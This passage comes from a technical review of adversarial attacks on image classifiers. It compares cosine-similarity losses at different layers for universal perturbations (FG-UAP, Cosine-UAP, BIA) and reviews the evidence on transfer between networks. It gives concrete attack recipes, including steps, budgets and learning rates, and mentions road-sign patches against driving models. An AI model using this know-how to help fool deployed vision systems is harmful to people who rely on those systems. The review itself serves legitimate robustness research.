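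Differences between classes are a bigger problem. Neural collapse pushes the class means as far apart as possible, whereas Ye and colleagues suggest that the differences between images "from even different classes" vanish. A perturbation that moves the "tabby cat" cluster needn't affect the "fire engine" cluster. In Ye and colleagues' own experiments, a perturbation trained on 32 images fools VGG-16 on about 97% of images. Those 32 images cover at most 32 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so similarity within a class can't account for the perturbation's success on the remaining 968 or more.

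Older explanations handle this case better because they concern the boundaries between classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions from many images to their nearest decision boundaries and found that these directions are highly redundant. They proposed that a low-dimensional subspace contains most of them, so a perturbation within it can change the classification of images of every kind. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves a version of this for boundaries that are locally flat. For curved boundaries, it proves that small universal perturbations exist if the boundaries near different images curve in shared directions, and it finds such directions in deep networks. Ye and colleagues also mention the shared subspace, but they derive it from collapse, which doesn't imply it.

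Their point about freedom depends on the network. In VGG-16 the feature has 4,096 numbers against 1,000 logits, but the final layer ignores the extra directions. In the "Base" vision transformer the feature has fewer numbers than there are logits, so it offers no extra dimensions. Yet among the transformers Ye and colleagues tested, their largest gain over a cosine attack on the logits came on a model of this width. The benefit of moving back one layer may come from measuring angles before the final layer stretches some directions more than others, and probably not from extra dimensions.

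Finally, collapse doesn't make a network easy to fool. When Su and colleagues trained networks on perturbed images, the clean and perturbed features collapsed to the same class means, and the networks resisted attacks on those images. Another method of robust training produced no collapse. Papyan and colleagues found that attackers needed larger perturbations as collapse progressed. *CÆNL* (2026), which uses collapse to guide training, therefore treats robustness as a separate measurement.

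### Batch normalisation and the sphere

In *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (2023), Ghose, Gupta and colleagues justify the cosine loss without mentioning classes. They start from batch normalisation, a step in many convolutional networks that shifts and rescales each coordinate of an activation to give it mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. An activation with d coordinates then has an average squared length of d. If the coordinates are nearly independent, large and small values balance out and almost every activation has a length close to √d. With 10,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the length typically varies by less than 1%.

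The activations then lie close to a sphere around the origin and differ only in direction, so angle is the natural measure of distance, and the point least like z is −z. Batch normalisation also centres the sphere at the origin. If the centre were at some other point c, the opposite of z would be 2c − z, and the attacker would need to know c.

The attack has two stages, because the cosine loss has no gradient at the clean image:

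1. For 20 steps, the attacker shortens the activation. This aims it at the origin and, beyond that, at −z. Changes to pixels can't move the activation along a perfectly straight line, so it also turns a little.
2. For another 20 steps, the attacker lowers the cosine between the clean and perturbed activations.

Each step combines the gradient signs from two neighbouring blocks (small groups of layers). In the standard setting, the attacker has no labels and only the first three-quarters of the network.

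Ghose and colleagues expect later layers to work better. According to a result for deep linear networks with batch normalisation, activations approach a normal distribution with independent coordinates as depth increases. In ResNet-18, the average absolute correlation between coordinates fell from 0.41 to 0.32 to 0.19 over three successive groups of blocks. The fit to the sphere is still loose. Squared lengths varied about 2.4 times as much as the theory predicts one-quarter of the way through ResNet-50, and about 1.7 times as much three-quarters of the way through.

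The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but only up to a point. The perturbation budget is 0.03 in rescaled pixel units, or about 1.7/255. ResNet-34 classifies 73.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly.

| Last block used (of 16) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, % | 54.5 | 35.8 | 26.2 | 13.2 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Ghose and colleagues call the attack insensitive to the exact layer once the layer is deep enough, which fits the last quarter of ResNet-34 but not the eight-block ResNet-18, where accuracy fell from 22.6% at block 6 to 7.8% at block 7 and 2.8% at block 8. A larger perturbation budget removes most of the difference between layers. At about 5.7/255, attacking even block 8 of ResNet-34 leaves only 5% accuracy.

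The sphere theory predicts this trend, but one would also expect it if later activations simply had more direct control over the answer. The control experiments help to separate the two explanations. On ResNet-50 with the smaller budget, the attack leaves 14.0% accuracy. Moving the target to a layer with no direct linear connection to batch normalisation raises this to 17.3%, and retraining the network with activations forced exactly onto a sphere lowers it to 11.2%. Both effects are modest. Replacing batch normalisation with a special initialisation called Fixup has a much larger effect, keeping accuracy at 72.9%, practically the clean level, though PGD on the label loss still reduces it to about 0.1%.

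Batch normalisation matters to this attack, but how closely the activations lie on a sphere explains little of the variation in its success. Results on vision transformers support this. Their layer normalisation gives every vector exactly the same length before a learned rescaling, but the attack leaves one "Base" transformer with 16.7% accuracy at the largest budget, compared with 0.4% for ResNet-50. The Fixup result doesn't extend to cosine losses in general, since Ye and colleagues succeed on VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation. They attack the last layer with a universal perturbation and a larger budget, and any of these differences could be responsible.

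Ghose and colleagues also report that their attack beats seven earlier feature attacks with the label terms removed. The best of those seven left ResNet-50 with 22.7% accuracy. Most of them start from random noise and increase a Euclidean distance, so they differ from the new attack in both starting method and distance measure. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the shortening stage is better than a random start followed by the same cosine loss.

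### Features that other models share

The argument against attacking the last layer starts from the reasoning behind the Activation Attack, which is that a perturbation can damage another model or task only if it disturbs features that the other model also uses. Last-layer features are specialized for one set of classes. Neural collapse takes this to an extreme, because a fully collapsed feature retains only the image's class. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reports settings in which more collapse on the training set goes with worse performance when the features are reused for another task.

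Retraining can change the last layers that an attacker would otherwise target. Ghose and colleagues took an ImageNet ResNet-50, froze all but its last group of blocks, and retrained that group with a new classifier for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Their attack used only frozen layers and cut accuracy from 71.2% to 2.3%. PGD with labels and full access to the retrained model cut it to 0.16%. An attack on the original last layer would have targeted features that the retrained model no longer computes.

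Su and colleagues found further evidence that a perturbation aimed at the output may not damage all the layers below it. They built simple classifiers from the early layers of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, assigning each image to the nearest class mean at that layer. These classifiers correctly labeled about 40% of the perturbed images, even though all of the perturbed images fooled the full network. In the early layers, classes clustered about as tightly for perturbed images as for clean ones. The perturbation's effect grew with depth, so it might barely affect a model that relied on features like the early ones. The attack used a label loss, and a cosine loss on the last layer could behave differently, but that loss doesn't reward damage to early layers.

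Whether early features are more widely shared between networks depends on how they are compared. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) finds that similarity between image networks is highest in the early layers and declines with depth, with a slight rise near the end. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also finds the first and last layers more alike than the specialised ones in between. On this evidence, the least shared layers are in the middle or fairly late, with the last layer a partial exception. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that whole networks become more alike as they get larger and better, even when their training objectives differ, which would weaken the case against attacking late layers.

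The last layer may be an exception because of neural collapse. Two classifiers trained on the same classes should end up with the same arrangement of centred class means, up to rotation and scale, so the angles between those means should match even if the individual feature values look unrelated. This similarity is of little use against a model trained on different classes.

### The same function through different activations

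In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove a result that seems at first to rule out transferring attacks on internal activations to other models. They consider a network that computes an activation φ(x) and a single output, w · φ(x). A second network uses the activation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input.

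Adding a vector v directly to the activation, without changing the input, changes the first network's output by w · v and the second's by w · (Qv), which are generally different. For example, if w = (1, 0) and φ(x) = (3, 4), the first network's output is 3. If Q is a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the second network has the activation (4, −3) and the weights (0, −1), so its output is also 3. Adding v = (−1, 0) lowers the first output to 2, but the second stays at 3.

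If Q is a random rotation (or reflection) in H dimensions and v is the most damaging vector of a given length for the first network, the ratio of the second network's damage to the first's is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Gupta and colleagues derive its distribution:

- The average is 0, and the sign is a coin toss, so v is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.
- The typical size is about √(2/(πH)), which is 3.5% for H = 512 and 1.2% for H = 4,096.
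- The chance that the size is at least t is no more than 2·exp(−(H−1)t²/2). For H = 512 and t = 0.2, this is less than 1 in 10,000.

The theorem concerns an attacker who can edit activations inside the victim, whereas a cosine attack changes only the input. In the theorem's setting, an input perturbation δ transfers perfectly, because the two networks give the same output for x + δ no matter how the attacker found δ. If Q is a rotation, the two networks also have the same cosine between clean and perturbed activations, so the attacker would compute the same loss and gradient on either one. The same is true if the networks differ only by reordered axes or flipped signs, which *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) gives as examples of trivial differences between activations.

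Real networks don't compute identical functions, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ by more than a rotation. Transfer then depends on whether the same change in pixels disturbs both networks, which the theorem doesn't address.

Their experiment with image classifiers follows the same division. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, identical except for the random seed, to about 95% accuracy. They then took 20 images of one class and optimised a single perturbation to make the networks assign them to a chosen second class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activation at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on the rest.

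The pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the networks used to make them, or slightly less well. The activation perturbations worked on the original networks but mostly failed on new ones. Those at layer 1 occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' activations have diverged least there. Raising the size limit strengthened the attack on the original networks but didn't improve transfer, and optimising on more networks didn't improve it either. The limits ran from 0.25 to 1 for both pixels and activations, although a change of 0.5 to a pixel isn't comparable to a change of 0.5 to an activation value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit would be about 64/255, far above the usual limits.

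Both versions used a loss on the target class, so neither tested perturbing the pixels with a loss on a hidden layer, as a cosine attack does. The Activation Attack of Inkawhich and colleagues did this with Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity, and its perturbations did transfer, often better than those made with a label loss.

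## Universal perturbations trained on last-layer features

Three attacks from 2021 and 2022 use cosine similarity to train universal perturbations against image classifiers. *Dominant Patterns* and Cosine-UAP compute it on the logits. FG-UAP computes it one layer earlier, on the last-layer feature, so it provides the main evidence for attacking that layer. All three use ImageNet classifiers and a budget of 10/255, so their fooling rates are roughly comparable.

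### Making the perturbation outweigh the image

Ye, Qin and colleagues used the pulling form of the loss, which maximises the cosine similarity between the outputs for δ alone and for x + δ. They trained on 40,000 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 per class, and tested on the other 10,000. They made ten passes through the training data in batches of 32, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01.

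To choose a loss, they compared three computed on the logits of VGG19. They scored each by its dominance ratio, the share of perturbed images that the network assigns to the same class as the perturbation when shown by itself.

| Loss | Dominance ratio |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 92.93% |
| Euclidean distance | 30.40% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 9.24% |

The gap between the first two may arise because an attacker can reduce the Euclidean distance between two outputs by making both shorter, even if their directions stay as different as before. Shortening them this way doesn't change their cosine similarity. The last figure is harder to interpret. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares probabilities, whereas logits can be negative, and the printed formula has the opposite sign from the usual one, so minimising it would push the outputs apart. If the code follows the formula, the 9.24%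 is weak evidence of how well the divergence works as a loss.

This experiment tested only the pulling form of the loss, and only at the logits. A dominance ratio also differs from a fooling rate, since a perturbation could change every prediction without sending the images to a single class. The result therefore only indirectly supports using cosine similarity to push a hidden activation away from its clean value, as FG-UAP does.

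The perturbations had fooling rates from 90.45% on GoogLeNet to 97.45% on VGG19, with 94.17% on ResNet152, a 152-layer convolutional network. Training also worked with images from outside ImageNet. With COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the fooling rate on ResNet152 was 93.45%. Training on 4,000 artificial images from only four classes gave rates of 82.62% on ResNet152 and 95.44% on VGG16.

Ye, Qin and colleagues also tested a perturbation on a different task. They froze the convolutional layers of VGG19 and retrained its fully connected layers to classify CIFAR-10, reaching 87.02% accuracy. The perturbation made on the original ImageNet network changed 89.47% of the new network's predictions. It turned nearly all of them into "frog", and about a tenth of the images were already frogs, so it could have changed at most about 90%. At the output of the frozen layers, the cosine between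 the activations for δ alone and for the perturbed images was about 0.95. The attack seems to have used the logits, since the main VGG19 perturbation has the same 92.93% dominance ratio as the one in the loss comparison, yet here it greatly disrupted the output of the layers that the two tasks shared.

### Pushing the logits away from their clean values

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, introduced Cosine-UAP, which minimises

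cos( s(x), s(x + δ) )

where s(x) is the vector of logits. This is the cosine loss with the logits as the target layer. They trained on images from the ImageNet training set and tested on the validation set, so the two didn't overlap. A thousand updates took about a minute on one graphics processor, whereas the original universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needs several hours.

As a control, they ran the pulling form as well. These are the fooling rates:

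| Network | Pushing away from s(x) | Pulling towards s(δ) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| VGG16 | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| VGG19 | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| ResNet152 | 90.2% | 80.2% |

Pushing is clearly better than pulling on the last three networks, and adding the two losses together did worse than pushing alone. But Ye, Qin and colleagues got 94.17% on ResNet152 with the pulling form, 14 points more than Zhang, Benz and colleagues got with nominally the same objective. Details such as the learning rate and the choice of training images can evidently matter more than the choice between the two losses, which is a reason to be cautious when comparing results across papers.

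Cosine-UAP needs little data. With 64 training images, varied by random rotations, crops and flips, it fooled VGG16 on 96.0% of test images. When Zhang, Benz and colleagues trained it on images of a single class, "quilt", the fooling rate was still 91.8% on VGG16 and 77.6% on ResNet152. This is further evidence against explaining universal perturbations by similarity within a class.

They also trained perturbations without photographs, using artificial "jigsaw" images, patchworks that imitate the smooth areas and mixed detail of natural pictures. The average fooling rate over the five networks was 84%, compared with 67.9% when Gaussian noise replaced the jigsaws.

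Mostly the same images keep their predicted class under different perturbations. Zhang, Benz and colleagues made several perturbations for VGG16 in separate runs. Of the 50,000 validation images, 1,282 kept their predicted class under one perturbation and 1,307 under another, and 1,028 were in both groups. By chance, the overlap would be about 34. The images that keep their class tend to contain many edges or repeated patterns. Fooling rates in the high nineties are therefore close to a ceiling, and a one-point gain there can mean fooling a large share of the remaining images.

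### Moving the loss back one layer

Ye and colleagues kept the pushing form and changed the target layer. FG-UAP trains a perturbation as follows:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take a batch of 32 images and compute the last-layer features h(x) and h(x + δ) for each.
3. Average the cosine between the two features over the batch, and compute the gradient of this average with respect to δ.
4. Update δ with Adam, using a learning rate of 0.02, and clip it to the budget of 10/255.
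5. Continue until training has gone through all the images ten times.

With 50,000 images, this comes to about 15,600 updates. For vision transformers, Ye and colleagues doubled the number of passes and halved the learning rate. They tested DeiT, a family of vision transformers with tiny, small and base sizes (DeiT-Ti, DeiT-S and DeiT-B).

| Network | Cosine-UAP (logits) | FG-UAP (last-layer feature) |
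|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.5% | 97.77% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.5% | 91.53% |
| VGG16 | 97.4% | 98.45% |
| VGG19 | 96.4% | 97.77% |
| ResNet152 | 90.2% | 95.59% |
| ResNet18 | 94.72% | 95.37% |
| ResNet50 | 95.44% | 96.43% |
| DeiT-Ti | 90.75% | 92.54% |
| DeiT-S | 81.13% | 83.47% |
| DeiT-B | 69.25% | 85.58% |

The last-layer feature performs better on all ten networks, by 0.6 to 2.4 points on eight of them, 5.4 points on ResNet152 and 16.3 points on DeiT-B.

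### How much of the gain comes from the layer

Ye and colleagues copied the Cosine-UAP figures for the table's first five networks from the 2021 paper. They ran both attacks themselves on the last five, so those comparisons are more informative.

The gain on ResNet152 is among the copied ones, and the layer probably accounts for only part of it. Ye, Qin and colleagues came within 1.4 points of FG-UAP on this network with a loss that was apparently on the logits, and they tested on separate images. Ye and colleagues also ran both attacks on ResNet152 with very small training sets. Cosine-UAP reached 88.77% and FG-UAP 89.24% with 64 images, and they reached 87.20% and 88.63% with 32. The gaps were therefore about 0.5 and 1.4 points, down from 5.4.

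FG-UAP's longer training doesn't seem to be responsible. When Ye and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 images, one per class, FG-UAP needed only about 640 updates to reach 94.83% on ResNet152, fewer than the thousand that Zhang, Benz and colleagues mention for Cosine-UAP. Other possible causes include the learning rate, the batch size and the choice of training images.

DeiT-B is stronger evidence for the last-layer feature, because Ye and colleagues ran both attacks on it. But they report one figure per attack, with no spread over repeated runs, and the two smaller DeiT models show gains of only about 2 points. A logit attack that happened to go badly on DeiT-B would produce the same pattern. Repeating the run with a few different learning rates would test this and take little compute.

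There is also a problem with the test images. Ye and colleagues trained on the 50,000 validation images and reported fooling rates on the validation set. They describe no split between the two, so they apparently tested each perturbation on its own training images. The 1,000-image experiment helps to estimate how much this matters:

| Network | Trained on 50,000 images | Trained on 1,000 images |
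|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.77% | 97.08% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.53% | 90.78% |
| VGG16 | 98.45% | 97.98% |
| VGG19 | 97.77% | 97.17% |
| ResNet50 | 96.23% | 95.82% |
| ResNet152 | 95.59% | 94.83% |

If the 1,000 images came from the same validation set, 98% of the test images had not been used to train these perturbations, and the rates still fell by less than 0.8 points. The overlap therefore probably inflates the main results by less than a point, but many of the gains over Cosine-UAP are only about a point. The 1,000-image perturbations still beat the published Cosine-UAP rates on all five networks where both exist, with the smallest margin, 0.3 points, on GoogLeNet.

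A small advantage for the last-layer feature is still a little surprising, because the logits contain everything that decides the class, and the logit cosine ignores changes to the feature that don't affect any score. But adding the same number to every logit can also change the cosine a great deal, even though it changes neither the predicted class nor the probabilities. If the logits go from (3, 1, −1) to (0, −2, −4), the first class still wins by the same margin, but the cosine between the original and new logits falls from 1 to about 0.13. None of these papers examines how far a perturbation can shift a trained network's logits in this way.

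Ye and colleagues compared only the last-layer feature and the logits, which are separated by a single linear map. The last-layer feature is probably a slightly better target than the logits, but they didn't try the loss at any earlier layer, so their results can't show that it is the best target.

An independent test comes somewhat closer to comparing distant layers. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran a large set of attacks on eight ResNet-50 models, one trained with labels and seven trained by self-supervised methods, which learn from images alone. They measured the ImageNet accuracy that remained under attack:

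| Universal attack | Model trained with labels | Range over all eight models |
|---|---|---|
| FG-UAP | 1.89% | 1.03–4.34% |
| DeepFool-UAP (the original 2016 method) | 13.67% | 8.59–24.25% |
| SSP (feature distortion) | 9.43% | 9.43–48.56% |
| L4A-base (lowest layer) | 26.73% | 7.83–51.13% |

FG-UAP is the strongest of these on every model. L4A-base, which attacks the lowest layer and is designed to survive later fine-tuning, leaves accuracy far higher on most models. But L4A-base also uses a different loss, based on the Frobenius norm (a measure of size) instead of an angle, so the table can't separate the effect of the layer from that of the loss. Unlike ordinary classifier training, the training of the self-supervised models never rewarded gathering the images of a class around one point. FG-UAP works just as well on these models, so the attack probably doesn't require strong neural collapse.

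### Steering images to a chosen class

FG-UAP as described so far doesn't choose the wrong answer. For a targeted version, Ye and colleagues add the logit of the desired class to the loss. (The printed formula has a plus sign, which would lower that logit when the attacker minimises the loss. Since the attack works, the code presumably subtracts it.)

Across eleven target classes on VGG16, targeted FG-UAP moved between 72.67% and 93.73% of images into the chosen class, with an average of 80.4%. DF-UAP, an earlier universal attack that works on the logits, averaged 70.9% and varied much more, from 24.27% to 91.40%. Both attacks did best when the target was "brain coral", the class that untargeted FG-UAP tends to push images into on this network.

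The cosine term may have contributed little to this result. Its gradient with respect to the last-layer feature shrinks as the feature gets longer, while the gradient of the target logit is always the target class's weight vector. Unless the attacker rescales the two terms, the logit term is likely to dominate for long features. An experiment with the logit term alone would settle this, but Ye and colleagues don't report one.

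### Transfer to other networks

Ye and colleagues tested each perturbation on nine networks. Part of their table of fooling rates follows, with the surrogate model in the first column and the victims across the top:

| Surrogate | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | ResNet152 | DeiT-Ti | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.04% | 98.44% | 45.76% | 25.43% | 13.83% |
| ResNet50 | 59.69% | 79.15% | 65.16% | 25.64% | 12.65% |
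| ResNet152 | 65.42% | 86.05% | 95.48% | 27.46% | 14.44% |
| DeiT-Ti | 28.53% | 49.59% | 22.47% | 92.54% | 20.48% |
| DeiT-B | 43.12% | 56.72% | 32.70% | 36.79% | 85.58% |

The perturbations often transfer well between convolutional networks, especially to VGG16, but they transfer poorly to transformers. The highest rate on a transformer in the table is 36.79%, from DeiT-B to DeiT-Ti, and no convolutional surrogate exceeds 32.26% on one.

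Ye and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks share vulnerabilities and that transformers don't. The table fits a simpler explanation at least as well, that some victim models are easier to fool than others. Averaged over the eight other surrogates, the fooling rate is 71% on VGG16 and 16% on DeiT-B. The perturbation made on DeiT-B fools AlexNet on 53.06% of images but fools DeiT-S, which has the same design as DeiT-B, on only 32.84%. If transfer depended mainly on shared features, this perturbation should fool DeiT-S more often than AlexNet.

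Part of the transfer into fragile networks may not depend on learned features. Zhang, Benz and colleagues mention that a random noise pattern changed 42.7% of VGG16's predictions, but they don't state its size. The DeiT perturbations change 50% to 57%. Without a baseline for random noise of the same size, it's hard to say how much of their effect is real transfer.

The table also has no results for Cosine-UAP, so it doesn't show whether moving the loss back a layer helped or hurt transfer. A partial answer comes from Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*. They trained perturbations with six different losses, one of them the cosine at the logits, under otherwise identical conditions: 20,000 training images, five passes, and the usual budget of 10/255. Four of their surrogate–victim pairs also appear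 in the FG-UAP table:

| Surrogate and victim | Cosine at the logits (Weng and colleagues) | Cosine at the last-layer feature (Ye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to GoogLeNet | 57.54% | 59.69% |
| ResNet50 to VGG16 | 80.94% | 79.15% |
| VGG19 to GoogLeNet | 52.48% | 54.64% |
| VGG19 to VGG16 | 92.52% | 95.53% |

The differences are at most 3 points and don't all favor the same layer. Since the two groups trained differently, the results show no clear difference in transfer between the two layers.

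The choice of loss matters more than that. When Weng and colleagues optimised the perturbation directly, cosine loss on the logits had the best average fooling rate on the surrogate networks, 96.11% against 94.21% for the best label loss. The gap was wider when the perturbations were transferred to other networks. Those made on ResNet-50 fooled four other networks on an average of 71.32% of images with the cosine loss and 61.53% with the best alternative.

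The ranking changed when Weng and colleagues trained a generator network to produce the perturbations. A label loss then beat the cosine loss, by 98.95% to 95.59% on the surrogates and by 77.63% to 73.33% in transfer from ResNet-50. The task isn't quite the same, because their generator adapts the perturbation to each image, but the result does mean that the cosine loss's advantage depends on how the attacker trains.

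None of the six losses produced perturbations that worked well against adversarially trained models. Perturbations that Weng and colleagues trained directly with the logit cosine on an ordinary ResNet-50 changed only 13% to 25% of the predictions of adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

### Universal perturbations in 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks on classifiers have improved mostly through changes to the training procedure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, use an ordinary label loss, with the network's own predictions as labels. Before each update of δ, they slightly adjust the network's weights and the training images so that the network classifies the clean images more confidently and is harder to fool. They trained on 10,000 images from the ImageNet training set and tested on the validation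 set.

DM-UAP, a 2025 attack by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, has an average fooling rate of 95.92% over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152, compared with 94.20% for Cosine-UAP. Their comparison didn't include FG-UAP, whose published rates on the same five networks average 96.22%, or 95.57% for the version trained on 1,000 images. So when a perturbation is tested on the network it was made for, a simple cosine loss on the last-layer feature still gives about the same fooling rate as the more elaborate DM-UAP. DM-UAP has the higher rate on GoogLeNet, and FG-UAP has the higher rate on ResNet152.

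Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, train a perturbation without photographs. They add noise to the perturbation during training, cut random pieces out of the result and enlarge them to use as training images. Their loss increases the size of the activations in several convolutional layers and doesn't use cosine similarity. The average fooling rate is 89.95%, against 84.05% for Cosine-UAP with jigsaw images. Most of the improvement comes from ResNet152, where the rate rises from 65.35% to 85.65%, while on GoogLeNet it falls from 87.57% to 81.43%. Because the training images, the layers and the loss all changed together, these results don't show that attacking several layers is better than attacking the logits.

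Fine-tuning a model doesn't seem to remove its weakness to universal perturbations. Çağatan and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on other image collections and attacked them again. The models that were most vulnerable to universal attacks on ImageNet mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.88. For attacks that make a new perturbation for each image, the correlation was only 0.12. These figures average over many attacks, so they aren't specific to FG-UAP.

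*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) bases a defence on how universal perturbations change hidden activations, especially in deeper layers. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for perturbations. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies how attacks transfer between driving systems built on models that combine images and text, where an attacker who puts a physical patch on a road sign may not know which model an approaching car uses.

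## Layer sweeps on image classifiers

FG-UAP compares the last-layer feature with the logits, which are only one linear map apart. A layer sweep covers more of the network. The attacker runs the attack at several depths with the same loss, perturbation budget and number of steps, and records how often the perturbations succeed at each depth. Success rates on the surrogate model and on other classifiers should be reported separately, because the best layer for one is often a poor choice for the other.

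Most layer sweeps on classifiers use a loss other than cosine similarity. One exception is *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, in which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to produce the perturbations.

### A generator trained on a middle layer

The Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) is meant for an attacker who doesn't know what the victim model classifies. The victim might classify bird species, while the attacker has only ImageNet and some networks trained on it. A label loss on ImageNet's classes may then disturb features that the victim doesn't use. Zhang, Li and colleagues expected middle-layer features to be more widely shared among networks, so they computed the loss there.

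BIA trains a generator G, a network that takes an image and outputs a changed version of it. After clipping the result to within 10/255 of the original, the attacker minimises

L(θ) = cos( h(x), h(x′) ), where x′ = clip( G(x) )

Here θ stands for the generator's weights, and h(x) is the surrogate's activation at the target layer. The surrogate's weights stay fixed. Training takes one pass through the 1.2 million ImageNet training images. The trained generator can then perturb any image in a single forward pass, including kinds of images that weren't in its training data. The zero gradient at δ = 0 shouldn't be a problem here, because an untrained generator doesn't reproduce its input exactly.

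In VGG-16, the target layer is Maxpool.3, the third pooling layer, which comes after the first 7 of the 13 convolutional layers. Its output has 28 × 28 positions with 256 values each.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested two additions. Random normalisation changes the brightness and contrast of both the clean and the perturbed image before the surrogate processes them:

RN(x) = σ · (x − μ′) / σ′ + μ

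The constants μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation. The attacker draws μ′ and σ′ at random, around 0.5 and 0.75. Since the surrogate normally begins by subtracting μ and dividing by σ, its first layer receives (x − μ′)/σ′. ImageNet's σ is about 0.225, so a σ′ of 0.75 cuts the contrast to roughly 30% of normal. The generator must therefore find perturbations that work on images with quite different statistics from ImageNet's. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, random normalisation lowered the victims' average accuracy on fine-grained tasks from 58.7% to 47.8%, while ordinary data augmentation with random crops, flips and colour changes weakened the attack, raising accuracy to 62.3%.

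The other addition is attention weighting. At each position, the attacker averages the clean activation over all its channels and takes the absolute value. This gives a map that tends to be bright where the main object is. The attacker multiplies both activations by the map and then takes the cosine:

L(θ) = cos( A ⊙ h(x), A ⊙ h(x′) )

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If the activations are flattened into single lists, each position's contribution to the dot product is multiplied by the square of its map value. The flattened cosine already favours positions with large activations, and the map strengthens that preference.

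### Results on unseen datasets

The coarse-grained tests used four datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (house numbers). The fine-grained tests used 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft types, with three victim networks for each. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the table gives average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column averages accuracy over the six ImageNet networks other than the surrogate.

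| Attack | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Other ImageNet networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 90.9% | 74.8% |
| PGD, label loss | 74.2% | 84.3% | 45.2% |
| DIM, label loss with random resizing | 71.6% | 71.5% | 21.1% |
| CDA, generator with a label loss | 66.0% | 69.9% | 37.3% |
| BIA | 59.9% | 51.1% | 28.7% |
| BIA with attention weighting | 59.7% | 40.7% | 22.7% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 57.3% | 43.2% | 20.6% |

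CDA, an earlier attack, is the best comparison because its generator has the same architecture and training length as BIA's. Replacing CDA's label loss with a cosine loss at a middle layer improves transfer in all three columns. The label loss is slightly better on the surrogate, VGG-16, where it reduces accuracy to 0.40%, compared with 1.55% for BIA.

DIM optimises each image separately and randomly resizes and pads it at every step. It beats plain BIA on other ImageNet networks but does far worse on the unseen datasets. BIA's advantage is therefore mostly in transfer to new tasks, and an attacker targeting another ImageNet classifier may do as well with a label loss and some input variation.

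The results behind these averages vary widely by dataset. BIA cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.3% to 22.5%, but on SVHN only from 96.0% to 90.4%. The generator needs varied training images. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained one on about 5,800 bird photographs, using a surrogate that classified birds, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only to 82.6%. The generator trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 lowered it to 57.4%.

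### Different victims, different best layers

Zhang, Li and colleagues then trained generators against shallow, middle and deep layers of four surrogates. In general, the shallow and middle layers gave perturbations that transferred better to unseen datasets, while the deep layers gave perturbations that transferred better among ImageNet networks. On ResNet-152, the best layers were:

| Victims | Best target layer | Depth in ResNet-152 |
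|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained tasks | Conv2_3 | 3rd of 50 blocks |
| Fine-grained tasks | Conv3_8 | 11th of 50 blocks |
| ImageNet networks | Conv5_3 | 50th of 50 blocks |

Conv3_8 counts as a middle layer in the paper, though it is less than a quarter of the way through the network. Conv5_3 is the last block, and averaging its output over the 49 positions gives the last-layer feature. The success of attacking Conv5_3 on ImageNet networks is therefore consistent with the argument for attacking late layers when the victim has the same classes.

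The pattern also fits the idea that an attack should disturb whatever features the victim shares with the surrogate. A network trained on tiny pictures or house numbers may share little with an ImageNet network beyond detectors for edges, colours and textures. Networks that classify birds or cars use larger photographs and usually start from ImageNet weights, so they would share more of the intermediate features. Other ImageNet networks have learned to separate the same 1,000 classes.

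Two details weaken the evidence for the deep layer. The ImageNet averages in the paper's main comparison include the surrogate, and if the sweep's averages do too, they mix white-box success with transfer. This probably matters little, because accuracy on the surrogate is so low that it can't vary much. The paper also used this sweep, which ran on the test datasets, to choose the layers for its main experiments, so the middle-layer results in the previous table may be slightly better than an attacker could expect on an unknown task.

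### Deep layers for the surrogate, middle layers for transfer

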